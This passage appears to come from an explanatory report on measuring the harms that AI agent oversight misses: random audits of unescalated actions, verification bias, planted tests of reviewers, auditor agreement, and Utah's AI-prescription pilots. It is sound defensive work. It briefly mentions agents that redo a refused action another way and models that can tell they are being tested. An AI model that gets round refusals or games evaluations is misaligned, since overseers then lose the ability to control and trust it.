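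The Dutch programme shows both effects. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares two groups of women, one screened in 1997–2006 and the other in 2007–2016. The recall rate was 1.2% in the first group and 2.8% in the second. The number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000 screenings, while the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 41% to 23%. Some of the extra cancers were probably found because more women were recalled, and some because the programme moved to digital images over the same years.

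An escalation prevents harm only if the person who receives it can recognise the danger. In the later Dutch group, doctors had failed to diagnose 2.8% of the screening-detected cancers after an earlier recall, so the follow-up tests usually found the cancer. If those tests had detected only 13.6% of cancers, the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, preventing one interval cancer would take around 600 extra recalls instead of 80 to 84. A unit's recall rate would then be almost useless for predicting how many cancers it misses.

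Even a competent second look can give false reassurance. Blanch and colleagues found that women in Spain whom doctors had recalled and cleared were almost nine times as likely as other women to develop an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) that reviewers classed as a clear miss. Their images may have been harder to read, or the further tests may have missed a real cancer. Similarly, a user who has approved an unusual command once and seen nothing go wrong may be too ready to approve it again.

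Researchers know this only because they followed up the women who were not recalled. Most breast cancers eventually cause symptoms, and hospitals and cancer registries record the diagnoses even when screening found nothing. But a password that an agent has leaked may cause no visible damage for months, and its owner may never connect the damage to the agent. Developers therefore have to look for missed harms by checking a sample of the actions that were not escalated.

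## Measuring missed harms directly: audits and planted tests

Lawyers have a routine way to check what a filter left out. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it usually finds with search terms or a trained model. The documents the search leaves out are called the null set. In an elusion test, a lawyer reads a random sample of the null set and reports the share that should have been handed over. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which the court found this test a reasonable and proportional way to estimate what the agreed keywords had missed.

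Sidley, another law firm, describes a patent dispute over a neck fan in which the two sides disagreed about whether one of them had produced all its relevant emails. That side had to run an elusion test. According to the decision on FindLaw, its null set held 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two that it should have produced. That is a rate of 0.08%, or about 490 documents in the whole null set. Because the sample contained only two, the 95% interval is wide, from about 60 to 1,800 documents.

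For an AI agent, the null set consists of the actions that ran without escalation. An auditor draws a random sample of them, reads what the user asked for and what the agent did, and decides whether each action was harmful.

### How many actions to audit

Often the auditor will find nothing, which still puts a limit on how common harm can be. If a share *p* of the unescalated actions is harmful, the probability that *n* randomly chosen actions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For small *p*, that gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, known as the rule of three:

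Upper bound on the harm rate = 3 ÷ number of actions audited

| Actions audited, none harmful | Upper bound on the harm rate | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |

Even the bound in the last row, 1 in 10,000, allows up to 100 harmful actions per million. If the auditor finds one harmful action, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so supporting the same bound would take about 47,000 audits.

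The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful action. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs twice as many audits to reach the same bound. The rule also assumes that the actions are independent, so 30,000 actions from a few hundred long sessions support a much weaker bound than 30,000 from separate sessions.

Knowing where their sample came from may also bias auditors. An article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists this among the problems with validating document reviews, where the person checking knows that someone has already judged every document irrelevant. A developer can reduce the bias by adding some escalated actions and some known dangerous ones to the sample, without telling the auditor which are which.

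### Sampling risky actions more heavily

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* points out that random sampling becomes increasingly burdensome when relevant documents are rare. Agents' logs show the type of each action, so auditors can sample risky types separately. Suppose 2% of unescalated actions are deletions, uploads or changes to permissions. If an auditor checks a random 600 of these and finds no harm, the harm rate within this class is at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Harmful actions of these types then make up at most 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000, of all unescalated actions. A simple random sample of all unescalated actions would need 30,000 audits to reach the same bound.

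The other 98% of actions would still need about 29,400 audits for a bound of 1 in 10,000. A developer can avoid most of that work only by ruling out serious harm another way, such as by confining those actions to a sandbox with no network access and backing up the files.

An auditor who finds harm has to weight the results by the size of each class. In an invented deployment, agents propose 1,010,000 actions in a month and escalate 10,000 of them, a rate of about 1%. The auditor checks 10,000 of the million actions that ran without escalation, drawing half of that sample from the risky class.

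| Class | Unescalated actions | Audited | Harmful in the audit | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, uploads and permission changes | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The harm rate in the audit is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, but the weighted estimate is 200 in a million, or 0.02%. Reporting the first figure would overstate the harm rate by a factor of 25. To find 50 harmful actions with a simple random sample, the auditor would have had to check about 250,000 actions.

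The zero in the second row is much less certain than the 200 in the first. By the rule of three, the routine class could still contain up to about 590 harmful actions. Each audited routine action stands for 196 others, so finding a single harmful one would have nearly doubled the total estimate. Mislabelling a single harmless action as harmful would have had the same effect, so a second person should check every routine action that an auditor calls harmful.

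A model can also screen all the unescalated actions and flag suspicious ones for the auditor to sample heavily. The auditor still needs a random sample of the actions the model did not flag, because the model may miss the same harms as the automatic reviewer.

### The bias from checking only escalated actions

Many teams closely review only the actions that reached a person, since those are already in front of them. In medicine, the resulting error is called verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely find the cases the first test missed.

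Suppose a careful check of the 10,000 escalations in the invented deployment shows that 100 were dangerous. The filter flagged all 100, so a team that checked nothing else would conclude that its detection rate was 100%. The audit of unescalated actions adds an estimated 200 harmful ones, which lowers the rate to 100 in 300, or 33%. If the routine class also contained the 590 harmful actions that the audit could not rule out, the rate would be about 11%.

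An elusion rate can therefore be low even when the filter misses most harmful actions. Only 0.02% of the actions that ran without escalation were harmful, but they made up two-thirds of all harmful actions.

The bias also carries over into later versions of the filter. If developers train or tune the filter only on escalated actions, it gets better at telling false alarms from the dangers it already catches, but it has no examples of the dangers it misses to learn from. Adding incident reports helps only with harms that somebody noticed.

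### Testing reviewers with planted dangers

An audit of unescalated actions measures the filter but not the person who answers the prompts. Airports measure their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software reveals that the item was artificial if the screener reports a threat, and reports a miss if the screener clears the bag. The airport learns how often its screeners detect the inserted threats during ordinary shifts, and which types of item they miss.

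A developer can do the same with approval prompts by showing a dangerous request and making sure that answering "Yes" runs nothing, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If users in the invented deployment refused 40 of 100 planted requests, their detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. That is precise enough to compare two prompt designs whose detection rates differ greatly. It is not enough to rank individual users, since the interval for a user who refused 4 of 10 tests would be about 12% to 74%.

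The result of a planted test applies only to dangers like those in the test. A command to erase the disk, planted in a session about fixing a web page, is easier to catch than a plausible upload of the wrong file. Developers can make the tests more realistic by adapting harmful actions found in their own audits and using file names from the user's project. They should also leave out requests that the filter would never escalate, because no reviewer would see those in practice.

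An employer can ask staff to consent in advance to unannounced tests at random times. Staff may then read prompts more carefully, but that matters less if the tests are permanent, because the measured rate then describes how people work from day to day. Alarming paying customers with a fake request to delete their data is harder to justify. A company can ask customers to volunteer, though volunteers may be more careful than other customers. Punishing people for missed tests will encourage them to refuse anything doubtful, so the developer also needs to track refusals of harmless requests.

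**Prevalence.** Planted tests increase the share of prompts that appear dangerous. In the invented deployment, 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, and 100 tests would double the share from 1% to 2%. If only 10 prompts were dangerous, the same tests would raise the share from 0.1% to 1.1%. Because of the prevalence effect, users probably detect a higher share of dangers than they would without the tests. As in Becker and colleagues' experiments, they may also catch more of the real dangers that resemble the planted ones. A developer could estimate the effect by randomly assigning some users one test per thousand prompts and others one per hundred.

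Automatic reviewers do not tire, so developers can plant many more tests among the actions these reviewers check. However, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when this happens. A test gives the model fewer clues if it closely copies a real action and appears in the middle of a real session.

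### Auditing approvals and tracing incidents

A developer can audit approved requests in the same way. In the invented deployment, users approved 9,700 of the 10,000 requests. An auditor who reads one in five of these approvals and finds 12 harmful actions can estimate that users approved about 60 harmful actions, with an interval of roughly 30 to 105. Adding the 200 harmful actions that ran without escalation gives an estimate of 260 missed harms.

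This audit also checks the planted tests. If 100 escalated actions were dangerous and users approved 60 of them, they refused 40%, the same share as in the tests. If they had refused 80% of the planted requests instead, those requests would probably have been too easy.

When something does go wrong, an investigator can trace the harm back to the action that caused it and find out how that action got through. The answer determines what to fix:

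| What the investigator finds | What probably needs fixing |
|---|---|
| An allow rule or the sandbox let the action run | The rule or the sandbox's limits |
| The automatic reviewer allowed it | The reviewer, or the information it receives |
| A person approved it | The prompt, or the number of prompts |
| A person refused it, and the agent did the same thing another way | Enforcement of refusals |

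An audit needs a sufficiently detailed log. Under the standard Besanson proposes, an auditor must be able to determine, for every action in the log, which constraints applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and what the system did in response. A program can check whether a log meets this standard. For approvals, the log should also keep the prompt as the user saw it. Auditors should see the prompt before they learn the outcome, because once they know that a command wiped a database, they will find it hard to judge whether the prompt gave any hint that it would.

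Comparing known incidents with an audit's estimate shows how incomplete the record is. If the team in the invented deployment had learned of 13 incidents, it would have known about only 5% of its estimated 260 missed harms. Howell and colleagues cite a similar share for hospital incident reports.

### When auditors disagree about what is dangerous

All these estimates depend on someone's judgement of which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Of the 125 actions, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. If the rest count as dangerous, the pragmatic reviewer would report 38 dangerous actions and the cautious one 80.

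Turan measured the agreement between the three with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for any number of reviewers:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of reviewers who gave an action the same label, averaged over all actions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if reviewers assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. Turan's result was a kappa of 0.52. If the three labels had been equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and this kappa would mean that pairs of reviewers agreed 68% of the time.

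Raw agreement can be misleading when most actions are harmless. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so the two-grader version of kappa is only about 0.44. If both graders passed everything, they would agree 100% of the time and kappa would be undefined, because nothing would show whether they could recognise a failure.

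Turan's figure is weak evidence about how much real auditors would disagree. The simulated reviewers had instructions to take different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was built in, and other instructions could have produced more or less of it. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed much more with each other (0.71) than either did with the pragmatic one (0.42 and 0.47). Simulated reviewers may also agree because a language model can repeat the same mistake in every role. A real auditor may know that a server is out of use or that a colleague needs a file, which no role description would supply. People would also probably agree more often about ordinary actions than about Turan's hard cases.

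A developer can measure how much its auditors disagree by having two people label the same actions independently and a third settle their differences. The auditors need a written definition that separates actions the user did not authorise from actions that did damage. If the disagreement remains large, the developer can publish two estimates of missed harm, one counting only the actions that both auditors called harmful and the other counting those that at least one did.

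### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

Utah regulators have authorized a pilot that gradually replaces approval in advance with audits afterwards. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The table is based on the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

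| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription |
| The rest of the one-year pilot | A physician reviews a sample afterwards, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

Accounts of the last stage differ. ABC News gives a 10% sample each month, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly samples.

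A physician must approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients and almost none after that, but a physician still checks every prescription until the final stage. Checking only a sample in the final stage avoids verification bias as long as the physician selects the sample at random and the company reports the results separately from the cases with known problems.

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The last two are weak tests with so few patients. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious event, the rule of three lets us conclude only that the rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. Even if 1% of patients had serious events, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100. If physicians agreed with the AI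 in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Such small numbers may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but they would not be for a riskier drug.

Agreement also has the same weakness as an approval rate, because a physician who approves every prescription without reading it agrees with the AI 100% of the time. The company could test for this by having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, or by planting some unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage, when none can reach a patient without approval.

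Utah's earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar review schedule. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000, followed by monthly reviews. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce responded in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

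### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, but an agent that rejects job applications probably would.

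Article 14 does not set an escalation rate or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. It comes closest to setting a rate for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This amounts to a 100% escalation rate for one type of decision, but a company could comply without knowing how often the two people wrongly confirm a match.

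These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products (VdA). The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on these standards is continuing, so they could still include a requirement to measure rates.

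Guidance specifically about agents is newer and voluntary. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Auditability and human oversight are two of the report's ten principles. Bengio and colleagues note that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and their summary sets no target or required measurement for auditability or human oversight.

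The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) goes further. It requires monthly counts of the renewals that the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The separate figure for accepted renewals is the useful one for measuring missed harms, because a mistake in those cases gives a patient the wrong drug. Doctronic must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases and report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware".

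For Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for outside auditors and "statistical validation". The head of the state's AI office describes the monthly reports more modestly in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, saying they cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed.

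### Figures to publish with an escalation rate

A developer who has done these audits and tests can publish the results in a few lines. The last column continues the example of the invented deployment, with made-up values for the incidents' routes and the auditors' agreement.

| Figure | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate, with its total | Logs | 10,000 of 1,010,000 actions (1%) |
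| Harmful actions that ran without escalation | Random audit, weighted by class | About 200, with up to 590 more among routine actions not ruled out |
| Harmful actions that a person approved | Random audit of approvals | About 60 (30 to 105) |
| Filter's detection rate | Audits of escalated and unescalated actions | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Reviewers' detection rate | Planted tests | 40 of 100 (31% to 50%) |
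| Known incidents, by route | Tracing each incident to an action | 13, of which 10 never escalated and 3 approved |
| Agreement between auditors, with their definition of harm | Two independent labels for each action | 90%, kappa 0.44 |
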